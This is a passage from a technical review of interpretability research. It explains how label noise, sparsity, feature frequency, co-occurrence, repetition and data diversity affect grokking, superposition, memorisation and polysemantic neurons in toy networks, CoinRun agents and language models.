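| 20% | 5.2% | 98.5% | 78.0% |
| 30% | 0.40% | 95.8% | 67.6% |

The last column uses each network as it was when it first fitted 99% of its training labels. At that point, the networks themselves got at most 0.1% of the test sums right. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens a procedure that is already present while the network memorises.

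Part of the 95.8% comes from the method. Swaroop also built networks without any training, using random phases for the two inputs and the sum of those phases for the answer, and with 256 neurons these reached 98.5%. The copy therefore needs little from the noisy network beyond matching frequencies and phases that add up. The method alone can't supply these, since copies made from random weights scored about 1 in 97, which is chance. But it does supply the perfect waves, which someone who didn't already know the solution would not have known to use. The procedure also failed for one of the five activation functions (the formula that turns a neuron's total input into its output), where accuracy was 0.8%. I take the result as strong evidence that the phase relation survives noise, and weaker evidence that the noisy network contains a complete procedure for addition.

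The amount of noise that destroys accuracy depends on the set-up. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) compared neural networks with recursive feature machines, which learn features by a different method, on modular arithmetic with 2 to 32% wrong labels. At 32%, the neural network's test accuracy was 68 percentage points higher than the recursive feature machine's, so it was at least 68%. Swaroop's networks scored 0.40% at a slightly lower noise level. The neural networks in *K-Inverse-RFM* did learn worse features as noise increased, and those learned at 32% were less useful than those learned at 16%.

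Researchers disagree about whether the rule and the memorised errors occupy different neurons. According to Swaroop, *To grok or not to grok* (2023) found that some neurons memorise and others generalise, and that they can be told apart by how regular their waves are. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) found that dividing a network into parts could improve its accuracy on new cases, but that memorisation and generalisation remained deeply entangled within neurons.

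Random errors like Swaroop's are the easiest kind to average out. When 30% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread over 96 wrong answers, each wrong answer has a probability of only 0.3%, against 70% for the right one. Mistakes on the web often repeat, as when many pages give Sydney as the capital of Australia, and a network could learn such a mistake as if it were a rule.

### Changes in the solution and changes in speed

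In the Omniglot experiment, the network could either copy a label or remember it, and burstiness and skewed frequencies changed which of these it learned to do. In the biography task, the network had to store the facts in its weights whether or not the data was skewed, but skew changed how long the plateau lasted and whose facts the network learned first.

In the grammar, a power law turned one sudden drop in classification error into a long decline. Under the theory, this apparently qualitative change occurs because the network learns the same rules at different times. For next-token prediction, even the long-run rate of improvement stayed the same. In Swaroop's networks, wrong labels made the accuracy collapse, but the phase relation survived.

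A change in speed can still determine what a network has learned by the end of training. In the grammar with 25 rules per symbol, a network with 100,000 examples would learn all the rules if they were equally common. With a = 1, it would learn only the ten or so most common rules.

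## How data statistics set the amount of superposition in toy models

A feature's frequency can determine whether a network stores it and how soon the network learns it. Researchers mostly study this in the small compression network of Elhage and colleagues, because it lets them set how often each feature occurs and count the stored features in the trained weights.

### The toy autoencoder

The network that Elhage and colleagues trained is an autoencoder, meaning that it learns to reproduce its own input. The input x is the list of n features described earlier. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and its other values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The network computes

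h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here h is the narrow layer, with m numbers, and W is a table of weights whose column Wᵢ is the direction that represents feature i. The network uses the same direction to write a feature into h and to read it back, which is called tied weights. It then adds an adjustable offset b for each feature, and the ReLU replaces negative results with zero.

Training minimises the average over inputs of

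loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Sparsity is about how rarely a feature occurs, and importance is about how much an error on it costs.

Without the ReLU, the best network with m dimensions gives one dimension to each of the m most important features and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, the network stored more of them by letting their directions overlap. The less important features began to share dimensions first.

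The length of Wᵢ is close to 1 for a stored feature and close to 0 for a dropped one. Adding up the squared lengths therefore gives roughly the number of stored features, and dividing m by this sum gives the dimensions per feature. A network with 60 features in 30 dimensions has half a dimension per feature. For a single feature, the corresponding measure is its feature dimensionality,

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

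where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The sum in the denominator includes the feature itself, so it measures how many features share that direction. A stored feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and a dropped feature has 0. Two features that point in exactly opposite directions, called an antipodal pair, have 1/2 each. In a pentagon, each feature adds 1 to its own sum, its two nearest neighbours add about 0.10 each and the other two add 0.65 each. The total is 2.5, so the dimensionality is 2/5.

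Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity of 400 identical features in a network with 30 dimensions. The average number of dimensions per feature stayed near 1 and near 1/2 over wide ranges of sparsity instead of falling smoothly. The fraction of a dimension given to each feature clustered at a few values that correspond to regular shapes, such as 2/3 for triangles and 3/4 for tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this regular geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model.

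All these measures depend only on the weights. Superposition density, the number of recoverable features per dimension, also requires a test of how well the network can read the features back. Shi and colleagues therefore count a feature only if its readout error is below a chosen tolerance.

### Why sparser features pack more densely

In the smallest case, the network has two features and one dimension. It can drop one feature or store both as an antipodal pair with weights 1 and −1, like French and dogs in the earlier example. The pair causes errors only when both features are active. If their values are 0.7 and 0.2, then h is 0.5 and the network outputs 0.5 and 0. Both outputs are 0.2 too low, so the error on each feature equals the smaller of the two values.

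Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, derive the general gain and cost of adding the second feature. With values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and equal importance, their formulas become

gain = p₂/3 − p₂²/4

cost = p₁₂/3

where p₂ is the probability that the second feature is active and p₁₂ the probability that both are. The gain is the error that the network would make on the second feature if it dropped it and always output its average value. The cost is the error when the two collide: the square of the smaller of two such random values averages 1/6, and the error affects both features.

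If the features are independent and each is active with probability p, the probability p₁₂ that both are active is p². Making both features ten times rarer cuts the gain to about a tenth and the cost to a hundredth. At p = 0.01, the gain is 0.0033 and the cost is 0.000033, so storing the second feature is worthwhile. At p = 0.5, the gain is 0.104 and the cost is 0.083. Above p = 0.57, the cost exceeds the gain, and the network does better without the second feature.

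Importance shifts this boundary. At p = 0.5, a second feature one-tenth as important as the first is not worth storing, because collisions spoil the readout of the first. At p = 0.01, the second feature is worth storing if it is at least about 1/200 as important as the first. Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a range of sparsities and importances, and found sharp boundaries between dropping a feature, having it share the dimension, and giving it the whole dimension.

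The ReLU is essential here. Shi and colleagues point out that a linear readout of an antipodal pair explains at most half the variance of each independent feature, however rare the features are, because every active feature produces a spurious negative value for its partner. The ReLU sets that value to zero, so errors occur only when both features are active at once.

Packing features more tightly than in pairs creates another kind of error. In a pentagon, an active feature produces a false reading of +0.31 times its value on each nearest neighbour, and the ReLU lets this through because it is positive. A negative offset can remove small false readings, but it also lowers the correct ones, so the network has to lengthen the directions to compensate. The tighter packing is worthwhile only if it is rare for several features to be active at once.

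The relevant measure of sparsity in a large network is the number of features that are active together. With 400 independent features, each active in 1% of inputs, only 7% of the non-empty inputs contain a single active feature. If each feature is active in 0.1% of inputs, the share is 81%. Antipodal pairs still work at 1% because each feature interferes with only one other, but denser arrangements produce many simultaneous errors.

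Guo and colleagues studied how this limits the number of features in networks with 10,000 equally important features. When all features were equally common, narrow networks still stored some of them fully and dropped the others. Wider networks stored more, until at a critical width they stored them all. This critical width grows roughly in proportion to

E × log(n/E)

where E is the average number of active features per input. For 10,000 features, reducing E from 50 to 10 cuts the critical width to about a quarter. The same features then fit into a quarter of the dimensions, so the number of features per dimension is about four times as high.

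### Features that occur together

Collisions are more common when the two features tend to be active together. Suppose each is still active in 1% of inputs, but the second is active in half of the inputs where the first is. Collisions are then 50 times as common as they would be if the features were independent.

| | Independent | Second active half the time the first is |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with both active | 0.01% | 0.5% |
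| Share of inputs with either active that have both | 0.5% | 33% |
| Variance recovered for each feature | 99.5% | 75% |
| Net reduction in loss from storing the second feature | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |
| Feature dimensionality of each | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The last three rows refer to an antipodal pair with weights 1 and −1. This pair still gives a lower loss than dropping the second feature, so a network might keep it, but the readout is much worse. With a 5% tolerance, the one dimension contains two recoverable features in the independent case and none in the correlated case. The weights are identical, so a count based on them would give two features per dimension in both cases.

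A larger network can also vary which features overlap. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on groups of features that always appeared together, the networks tended to place features from the same group at right angles and let features from different groups overlap. If there was too little room for that, they placed the features in a group close together. With even less room, they merged two features into a single direction. In the one-dimensional example, merging works better than the antipodal pair once the second feature is active in just under 60% of the inputs where the first is active.

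Features that exclude each other have the opposite effect. If a page can be in French or Japanese but never both, the features for the two languages can form an antipodal pair and never collide, even if each language accounts for 40% of the pages. Independent features with the same frequencies would collide on 16% of pages. Elhage and colleagues found that mutually exclusive features did tend to interfere with each other in their networks.

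A density measured on independent features can be too high or too low for natural data with the same sparsity. It is too high if features that share directions often occur together, and too low if many features never occur together and the network can assign them to shared directions. A network that has learned which features occur together can avoid many collisions, but only if it has enough dimensions. When a document about football activates dozens of football features at once, those features need nearly orthogonal directions, even if each is very rare in the corpus.

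Such clusters also make the number of active features more variable. Guo and colleagues calculate that greater variability raises the loss even if the average stays the same, and they expect it to raise the critical width too. Their calculation treats all features as interchangeable, so it leaves out the benefit of pairing features well. Correlations can even help the readout. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) reports that in a network trained on word statistics, a linear readout worked for the 522 most frequent words but not for 4,073 others.

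### Which features a network stores when frequencies differ

Elhage and colleagues started with five features arranged in a pentagon, each active in 5% of inputs, and then changed the frequency of one. When it became more common, the other four moved away from it. When it became rarer, they moved closer, and past a certain point the network stopped representing it and rearranged the remaining four into two antipodal pairs.

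Guo and colleagues found the same pattern in networks with 10,000 features. They let frequency fall as a power of rank with a small exponent such as 0.2, which makes the most common feature about five times as frequent as the average. As width increased, the networks stored the common features first and the rare ones last. Compared with networks trained on equally common features, they needed a larger width to store every feature but had a lower loss at a given width, because the common features accounted for more of the data and got more room. A network trained on equally common features can therefore store more of them and still have a higher loss.

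The exponents in these experiments are well below that of Zipf's law for words, which is about 1. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) covered exponents from 0 to 2. Most of its networks had 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, with an average of one active feature per input.

They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay. Under ordinary weight decay, a feature keeps its direction only if it reduces the loss enough to outweigh the penalty. Liu and colleagues also used a negative version, which pushes each feature's direction towards length 1 whether or not the feature is common. They counted a feature as stored if its direction was longer than 1/2. The two versions led to two regimes:

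- In weak superposition, the network stores roughly as many features as it has dimensions. These are the most common ones, with little overlap, and it ignores the rest.
- In strong superposition, it stores practically all the features, and their directions overlap.

In ideal weak superposition, a network with 30 dimensions stores only the 30 most common features. If there are 1,000 features with frequencies proportional to 1/rank, those 30 account for 53% of all feature occurrences. If all 1,000 were equally common, any 30 would account for only 3%. A network therefore loses much less by storing only a few features when the distribution is skewed.

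In strong superposition, the same network stores all 1,000 features, but not equally well. Liu and colleagues found that the features split into two groups. The most common features, about m²/2 of them (450 in this example), had directions slightly longer than 1 and small overlaps with each other. The rarer features had directions slightly shorter than 1 and overlapped more with each other. A rare feature still has a direction, but its readout is more likely to pick up other rare features, so counting it as equal to a common feature overstates how much the network can recover.

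The same data can lead to either regime. Guo and colleagues trained without weight decay, and their networks always stored more features than they had dimensions, but stored every feature only above the critical width. The density in a toy model therefore depends on its width and training procedure as well as its data, even if the frequencies in that data exactly match those in natural data.

Liu and colleagues then looked for strong superposition in four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the final weight matrix, which has one direction for each token. The models have more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. Token frequencies followed a power law with an exponent of about 1, yet even the rarest tokens had directions of nonzero length. The average squared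 overlap between directions was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, as in the strongly superposed toy networks. They conclude that the models are in the strong superposition regime.

The evidence supports this for tokens in the final matrix, but it reveals little about how many other features the models store. Tokens are part of the model's design, and each has a direction before training starts. Comparing overlaps is also a weak test, because random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m too. Exactly one token comes next at each position in a text, so two tokens are never both correct, which makes tokens an easy case for superposition. Features such as "is about football" or "is sarcastic" can be active together, and nobody has a complete list of such features to check.

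Language models may also reach this state for a different reason than the toy model does. Liu and colleagues note that language models reach it without the negative weight decay that produced it most reliably in their experiments. They suggest that the usual next-token prediction loss may be responsible, since it rewards a model for pushing a rare token's direction away from contexts where the token would be wrong. A rare token would then be represented mainly so that the model can avoid predicting it.

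### Training examples stored as features

The experiments described so far drew new inputs at every training step, so no example was repeated. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of toy network on fixed training sets of different sizes. Each of the 10,000 features was active with probability 0.001, so an input had about ten active features. The network had two dimensions, which let the researchers plot its directions on a plane. They scaled every input so that its squared values summed to 1.

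With few training examples, the directions of the features formed no recognisable pattern, but the network mapped the training examples to the corners of a regular polygon, one example per corner. It had stored the examples, rather than the features, in superposition. To measure this, Henighan and colleagues applied the formula for feature dimensionality to the examples and found that each of T examples in two dimensions had a dimensionality of 2/T.

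Training examples are well suited to superposition because the network processes only one at a time, so two stored examples are never active together. The examples here also have little in common, since two random inputs share an average of 0.01 active features and about 99% of pairs share none. If the examples are placed on a circle, each has a larger projection onto its own direction than any other example does, and a suitable negative offset can suppress all the others. With unlimited numerical precision, a network could store any number of completely dissimilar examples this way.

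With many training examples, the network stored five features in a pentagon and largely ignored the other 9,995. In Henighan and colleagues' runs, the polygon of examples began to break up at about 700 examples, and the pentagon of features appeared at about 5,000. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, saw the same three stages in a replication that appears with the paper, but the changes came at about 100 and 20,000 examples. Neither he nor the original researchers could explain the difference, so the exact dataset sizes at which the changes occur are unreliable.

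Test loss, the error on new inputs, was highest in the middle stage. More data first made the network worse and then better, a pattern called double descent. The peak also appeared in networks with more dimensions. Strong weight decay removed the peak, and longer training made it larger.

In the original two-dimensional runs, the loss on new inputs peaked at only about 1.01. A network that always outputs zeros has a loss of exactly 1 on these inputs, because their squared values add up to 1. The network at the peak therefore did slightly worse than one that always outputs zeros, and a network that stores five features out of 10,000 can't do much better. In Jermyn's replication, the loss at the peak reached 5,000. The experiment is good evidence of what the weights contain at each stage, but poor evidence of how much memorisation would harm a practical network.

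Jermyn also asked what determines when a network switches to representing features. The timing depended on how often the features appeared, but not on the weight decay. In two-dimensional networks, the switch came when each feature had appeared about ten times in the training set. This makes sense if a network needs examples of a feature in several combinations before it can separate that feature from the others present. The rule fitted less well for networks with more dimensions.

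Repeating an example can reverse the switch from storing examples to storing features. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, the network stored that example and four features, rather than five features. With more than five repeated examples, the network stored five of them and no features. Examples with only two or three copies usually had no such effect.

A rough calculation gives the number of copies needed. Let q be the probability that a feature is active, N the number of features, T the size of the training set and R the number of copies. Storing a feature helps on the qT examples that contain it. Storing a repeated example helps with about qN active features in each of its R copies, which makes qNR in all. The two benefits are equal when

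R = T/N

and the sparsity cancels out. With 30,000 examples and 10,000 features, T/N is 3, which fits the change between three and five copies. Jermyn's experiments roughly confirmed that the required number of copies grows in proportion to T/N when the training set is large. In a larger dataset, an example therefore needs more copies to displace a feature, because every feature has also become more valuable.

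This may explain how Pythia came to recite the strings that Prashanth and colleagues found. A software licence that appears thousands of times in the training data can warrant its own direction, even though the model has seen plenty of other text. Competition for space is much less severe in a large language model than in a network with room for five items, so storing a licence need not displace anything important.

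### Few and many examples in the same corpus

In the experiments of Henighan and colleagues, all features were equally common, so they all passed the threshold of about ten appearances at nearly the same dataset size. A natural corpus has no single size at which this happens. In the earlier example of a text that follows Zipf's law, the most common word occurs 60,000 times. If each word counts as a feature, about 6,000 features occur at least ten times, and together they make up 80% of the text. The other 54,000 occur fewer than ten times.

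Collecting more text moves some words above the threshold, but new rare words appear below it. With ten times as much text, all 60,000 of the original words would occur at least ten times. Under an ideal Zipf distribution, however, another 540,000 words would appear that occur less often, and the share of the text made up of words above the threshold would rise only from 80% to 83%. A natural corpus of any size is therefore in the many-example regime for its common features and in the few-example regime for its rare ones.

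The threshold of ten should not be applied literally to language models, because it comes from networks that trained on their whole dataset 50,000 times, while a language model usually sees each text about once. The threshold also concerns only whether a feature appears often enough to be learned. Most of the 10,000 features in the toy experiment did, but the network had room for only five.

A small experiment on handwritten digits suggests that one network can contain both kinds of storage. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the original study, trained a network with 512 hidden neurons on MNIST and looked for training images that had a direction almost to themselves. Most images had about the same dimensionality, but a few had nearly 100 times the typical amount, and these tended to be strange outliers. Olah calls the result far from conclusive, although Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student, reproduced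 it closely. The outliers resemble the atypical images with high memorisation scores in Feldman and Zhang's experiments, but Olah did not retrain the network without them, so it is unclear whether the network had memorised them in that sense.

If features pass from one regime to the other at different dataset sizes, the peak in test loss should also spread out. At any given size, only the features near their own threshold would be in the middle stage, where test loss peaks, and improvements on common features could hide the errors on them. The overall loss could then fall smoothly while the network still stores individual examples for much of the long tail.

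## Why neurons respond to unrelated things, and what data diversity changes

Researchers count feature directions in toy networks, but in a trained network they start with single neurons. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) cites a well-known neuron in an image network that responded to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. A shortage of dimensions could explain such polysemantic neurons, but it can't be the only cause, because they also appear in small networks that have enough neurons for every feature.

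Clean data make it easier to decide which properties are unrelated. If the input features are independent, a neuron that combines two of them is clearly polysemantic, as *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) points out. This is harder to judge in natural text, where a neuron that responds to "bank" on pages about rivers and on pages about loans may only be detecting the word. According to *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), such shared word forms distort the usual measures of superposition.

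### Features that share a neuron by chance

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue that a network's random initial weights can cause two features to end up on one neuron. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a network much like the toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features, so it could give every feature its own neuron. Each training input contains exactly one feature, and all features are equally common.

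Training also penalises the size of the network's activations. It strengthens each of a feature's weights in proportion to its current size, while the penalty weakens them all by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until only one neuron still responds to the feature, usually the one where the feature's random starting weight was largest.

Sometimes two features have their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false reading of the other, and training moves at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features form an antipodal pair, like French and dogs in the earlier example. The final ReLU removes the false readings, so training doesn't push them apart.

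With n features and m neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features. Each pair has a 1/m chance of starting on the same neuron, and half of those pairs have opposite signs, so

expected number of polysemantic neurons ≈ n²/(4m)

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the formula fitted their counts fairly well. The expected number of polysemantic neurons falls below one only when the layer has more than 16,384 neurons, which is 64 times the number of features.

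The result may depend on each input containing at most one feature. In a comment on *Incidental polysemanticity*, one reader predicted that if features often occurred together, the number of polysemantic neurons would drop sharply, probably to zero with enough training. The team replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice, but agreed that the question was worth testing.

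In heavy-tailed data, both explanations could be right about different features. Two common features occur together often enough that training favors separating them, whereas two rare ones almost never occur together. A long tail should therefore leave more pairs of rare features sharing a neuron by accident. In natural data, features from the same topic often occur together, so training should separate them more than features from different topics. The pairs that still share a neuron would then look especially unrelated to a person.

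It is unclear how much of this applies to large networks, because the activation penalty that leaves each feature on a single neuron is not very common in practice. *Incidental polysemanticity* leaves open whether most polysemantic neurons in real networks come from chance or from having too few neurons for the features.

Co-occurrence has the opposite effect in sparse autoencoders. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that the directions they learn become polysemantic when features are often active together, even if not positively correlated. For example, two independent features that are each active in half of all inputs are both active in a quarter of them. The autoencoder must reconstruct the activations accurately while using few directions, and merging such features helps with both. A mixed direction in an autoencoder is therefore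 weak evidence that the original network mixes the same features.

### Overlapping codes with neurons to spare

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) reports another kind of sharing in networks that compute logical formulas. One network had 16 true-or-false inputs and 16 hidden neurons. Its formula paired the inputs into 8 clauses and was true if both inputs in at least one clause were true. The training set contained 30,000 random examples, each with two to six true inputs, and the formula was true for half of the examples.

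The network assigned each clause a code, a group of several neurons that all respond when both of the clause's inputs are true, even though eight neurons would have been enough to give every clause its own. The clause "input 3 and input 11" used neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15, while "input 9 and input 13" used 0, 6, 8 and 14. Neuron 4 responded to four different clauses.

The network can still tell the clauses apart because the codes overlap only partly. Inputs 3 and 11 belong to the same clause, and when both are true they reinforce each other on six neurons. Inputs 3 and 4 belong to different clauses and reinforce each other on only two, neurons 0 and 4. Neuron 3 also responds when inputs 3 and 4 are both true, and it counts as evidence for "false", which cancels the remaining signal.

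Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are many more of them than non-overlapping ones. As a rough count, if each of the 16 neurons may respond to one clause or to none, it has 9 options, and the layer has 9¹⁶, or about 2 × 10¹⁵, possible arrangements. If each neuron may respond to any set of clauses, it has 256 options, and the layer has about 3 × 10³⁸. Most of these arrangements would not compute the formula, and the number of arrangements is not the number of places where training can settle. Adler and colleagues present the explanation as a hypothesis and say they would like more evidence or a proof.

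The larger experiments used clauses of four inputs. With 4 clauses and 64 neurons, about 14 neurons coded for each clause, which makes 56 in total if no neuron is shared. But only about half of the neurons, roughly 32, counted as evidence for "true", so some had to code for more than one clause, even though there were 16 neurons for every clause. Errors began when there were as many clauses as neurons. By then, each clause had only about two coding neurons.

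In these experiments, all clauses were equally likely. If some clauses were rare, mistakes on them would add little to the training loss, so a nearly full network would probably give them smaller codes or none at all. Training would also include fewer of the wrong combinations that involve a rare clause, so it would do less to separate that clause's code from the others. Adler and colleagues did find that the mix of examples affects the neurons, with very few counting as evidence for "false" when 90% of the examples were true instead of 50%.

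### Telling the causes apart

All three explanations predict neurons that respond to unrelated things, so we can't identify the cause from the responses alone. Making the layer wider can help tell them apart, because they predict different results.

| Proposed cause | Data in the basic experiment | Likely effect of a long tail | Effect of a wider layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few dimensions | independent features, equally common | more sharing among rare features, until the network drops them | no longer applies once every feature can have a neuron |
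| Chance alignment at the start | one feature per input, equally common | more accidental pairs among rare features | number falls in proportion to 1/width |
| Overlapping codes | logical formulas, clauses chosen equally often | smaller and less separate codes for rare clauses | overlap remains with neurons to spare |

The long-tail column's entries for the last two causes are predictions, because the experiments described here kept the features or clauses equally common. Retraining the network starting from different random weights would be another test. Accidental pairs should change from run to run, while pairs that form because their members rarely occur together should be more stable.

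*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists other possible causes of polysemantic neurons. Feature directions may not line up with the neurons, as in the earlier example of the rotated map. Noise during training, such as dropout, can also lead a network to store the same feature redundantly. A wider layer would not necessarily remove polysemantic neurons that arise in these ways.

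### Game-playing agents trained on more levels

So far, the researchers have chosen features we could understand, and only the neurons were confusing. A network trained on narrow data may have features that mean nothing to a person. Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in *Understanding RL Vision* with CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs to the right, avoids enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels at random.

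They trained a network to play the game from images of the screen. The network chose actions and estimated its chance of finishing the level. The researchers worked out how much each neuron in a middle layer contributed to this estimate, then combined the neurons into a few directions and checked which parts of the screen activated each one. Some directions responded to recognisable objects, such as coins, enemies or buzzsaws.

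To check one of these, they edited the network's weights to remove the buzzsaw direction. The share of levels that the agent failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and its other abilities did not measurably change. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, the share was higher, at 32.2%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them.

The researchers found interpretable directions mainly in this middle layer. The earlier layers seemed to store particular arrangements of coloured pixels, and the later ones responded to hard-to-interpret mixtures of objects. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects widely, but it has only a handful of visual patterns and a few simple rules. This led Hilton and colleagues to propose the diversity hypothesis, which says that interpretable features tend to appear at a given level of abstraction if and only if the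 training data vary enough at that level.

The "only if" part depends on generalisation. A network that can memorise its training data does not need a general coin detector, and features that are not general are unlikely to make sense to a person. The researchers expect the "if" part to hold very often but not always, because a feature must also be relevant to the task.

They tested the hypothesis by training agents on fixed sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with two agents for each set size. Two researchers then rated eight features from each agent without being told the number of levels. The researchers judged whether a feature consistently picked out the same objects and whether its effect on the estimate made sense. For instance, a background object should not affect the estimate. The table averages the published results over the two agents for each set size, and the ratings are also averaged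 over the two researchers.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable | Range of the four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% | 4–53% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% | 6–23% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% | 10–21% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% | 24–45% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% | 54–90% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% | 75–90% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% | 70–96% |

Every agent completed more than 99% of its training levels, so the difference did not show in training performance. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the estimate of success rose smoothly through each level, as if the network had memorised how long the level would last. The agent's features focused on irrelevant background objects.

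The trend is large, but the ratings are subjective. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other researcher rated 8.75% as interpretable. The raters could also sometimes guess the number of levels from how smoothly the estimate rose, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. Hilton and colleagues call the results primarily illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

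Fewer levels can also mean more repetition. If two agents play for the same amount of time, an agent with 100 levels sees each level about 1,000 times as often as an agent with 100,000. In the toy networks Adam Jermyn trained, repeated examples displaced features even when the rest of the data was plentiful. The CoinRun experiment can't separate the effect of few levels from the effect of many repeats.

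### Tests and possible counterexamples

Other work on the same kind of game supports the link between diversity and generalisation. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. The agents became good at the first several levels but performed poorly when the order was random, because they had learned almost nothing about levels in general. The experiment measured performance and not the features inside the agents, so it doesn't show how diversity affects those features.

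Visual variety had less effect than the hypothesis might suggest. Hilton and colleagues retrained their agent with randomly generated pictures for the game's objects, and also tried adding noise to the images. They then used a standard method to search for an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. It still produced only featureless clouds of colour, perhaps because the agent could still play well by recognising small groups of pixels. They suggest that diversity may need to be judged relative to what the task requires.

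Diverse data are not enough to make features easy to find, because the choice of network matters too. In an agent with 12 image-processing layers, the object features were spread over several layers and mixed with less interpretable ones. Reducing the number of layers to 5 concentrated the object features in a single layer.

The network with 8 clauses still had polysemantic neurons after training on 30,000 varied inputs, but its codes are easy to understand once a researcher looks at groups of neurons. It is another counterexample to the hypothesis only if a feature has to be a single neuron, and Hilton and colleagues themselves looked for features in combinations of neurons.

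Measuring interpretability on a larger scale is a more serious problem. Many researchers have a language model describe a feature, then score the description by how well it predicts when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that these scores do not separate sparse autoencoders on trained networks from those on networks with random weights. A random network can preserve the sparse structure of its input, so a feature may get a clear description even though the network has learned nothing. If researchers tested the diversity hypothesis with these scores alone, varied text could produce high scores only because the text contains clear patterns.

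### Clean data and narrow data

Clean data can make features easier to identify even though narrow data can make them meaningless, because clean data need not be narrow. A program generates every CoinRun level from known rules, yet the set of 100,000 levels varies enough to produce recognisable object features. The set of 100 levels comes from the same rules, but an agent can memorise it. The addition table is also clean, and it varied enough for Nanda and colleagues' network to learn the rule.

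Adding more levels also leaves some correlations in place. Every CoinRun level ends with a coin and a long wall. Suppose the agent's estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Hilton and colleagues use this example to explain why objects sometimes had the opposite effect from the one expected. To find out what the coin alone contributes, researchers would need levels in which the coin and the wall appear separately.

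A natural corpus can be diverse for common subjects and narrow for rare ones. It may mention dogs in a million different contexts but an obscure village in only three. If the diversity hypothesis applies to each subject separately, a language model could have a clear feature for dogs and little more than stored sentences for the village. If the need to generalise across the whole corpus is enough to produce clear features, the model could represent the village with features it learned from other villages.

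Experiments in CoinRun could help separate these possibilities. Researchers could make buzzsaws rare while keeping the other objects common and varied. One group of agents would meet buzzsaws in only 100 levels and another in 10,000, with the same total number of encounters, so only the variety of situations would differ. Raters who don't know which agent they are looking at could then judge the buzzsaw feature, with a random network for comparison. The researchers could also remove the feature and check whether the agent starts to fail at buzzsaws in new levels.

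If only the agents with 10,000 buzzsaw levels developed a clear buzzsaw feature, that would suggest an object has to appear in many different levels for agents to develop a clear feature for it. If both groups developed one, variety in the rest of the game would be enough. Comparing either group with agents that encounter buzzsaws more often would then measure the effect of rarity itself.

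## Toy models trained on real word statistics

To train the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, researchers need a complete list of the features in every input. Nobody has one for a web page, but researchers can list all the words on it. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) treated each word as a feature and trained the toy network on real passages. The features then occur together as they do in ordinary writing, and the researchers still know which ones are present. They call the set-up Bag-of-Words Superposition, because a "bag of words" records which words a text contains but not their order.

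### From Wikipedia to lists of zeros and ones

Prieto and colleagues built their dataset from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They removed prepositions and other very common words such as "the", then kept the 10,000 most frequent remaining words. They turned every passage of 20 consecutive lines into a list of 10,000 numbers, with a 1 for each word that appears in the passage and a 0 for the rest. This gave about 1.6 million lists for training and 180,000 for validation. The network compresses each list into a narrow layer, usually of 200 to 1,000 dimensions, and reconstructs it using the same weights, as in the original toy model.

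The passages seem to overlap. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "wikitext"*, the corpus has 1,801,350 training lines. A 20-line window that moves down one line at a time has 1,801,331 possible positions, which equals the number of training and validation lists combined. Neighbouring passages would then share 19 of their 20 lines. If the researchers split the passages at random, nearly every validation passage has close copies in the training set, so the validation scores are a weak test of how the model handles new text. The general pattern probably doesn't depend on the overlap, since a second run on a web corpus used non-overlapping windows and also produced clusters of related words and a circle of weekdays.

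### Interference that helps the readout

In this network, the readout of feature i is

x′ᵢ = ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

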